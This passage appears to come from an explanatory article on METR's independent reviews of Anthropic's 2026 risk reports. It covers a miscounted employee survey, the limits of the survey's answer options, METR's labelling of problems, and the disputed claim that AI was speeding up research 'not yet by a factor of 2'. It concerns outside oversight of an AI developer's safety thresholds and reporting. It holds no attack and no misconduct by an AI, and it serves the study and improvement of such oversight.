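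| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged answers that implied low risk. | The survey questions |
| One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. | Private correspondence |

A careful reader of the public report could have found the gaps in the reasoning but could not have known that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", because the report gave only the total. Even if the report had included a field for "number of employees who answered no", Anthropic could still have entered 16.

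The survey's answer options were a more serious weakness than the miscount. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% had to tick the same box, so even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting employees enter any percentage. It also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result, although METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on those employees.

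METR reserved the label "critical" for problems that would make it significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion. It labelled no problem critical in this review because it already accepted the conclusion on outside evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. METR says that without this evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have used the label. Someone who scanned the review for "critical" could therefore miss that the report had failed to support its conclusion.

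METR also wrote an updated version of the review that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount. This version moves the problem to an appendix and finds no fault with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends the original to readers because it describes the report as the reviewers received it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One question was whether AI had begun to speed up the company's research dramatically. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

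Anthropic's public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

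METR therefore found the problem in a document the public could not read. The public statement was clear and had no visible gap. A reader could have asked how far below 2 the estimate was, but only Anthropic could have answered. A required field for the range of plausible values might have exposed the doubt, or Anthropic might have redacted the entry.

METR also had evidence from outside the report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducting about 15 interviews and examining internal data. They concluded that by October, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

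The evidence was too uncertain for METR to prove that Anthropic had been above the threshold in August. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These ranges are far wider than the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Its criticism is best understood as one of false precision, since "not yet" implied more certainty about which side of the threshold the estimate was on than the evidence supported.

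The August report's misalignment section had numbered claims and its section on automated research was less formal, but the reviews of the two sections differed too much to isolate the effect of format. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section from the internal report alone, in what they call a relatively lightweight review. Reviewers spent weeks investigating the other section with internal data. If METR found more problems in one section than the other, the cause could be the format, the access, the time spent or the quality of the argument.

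METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.
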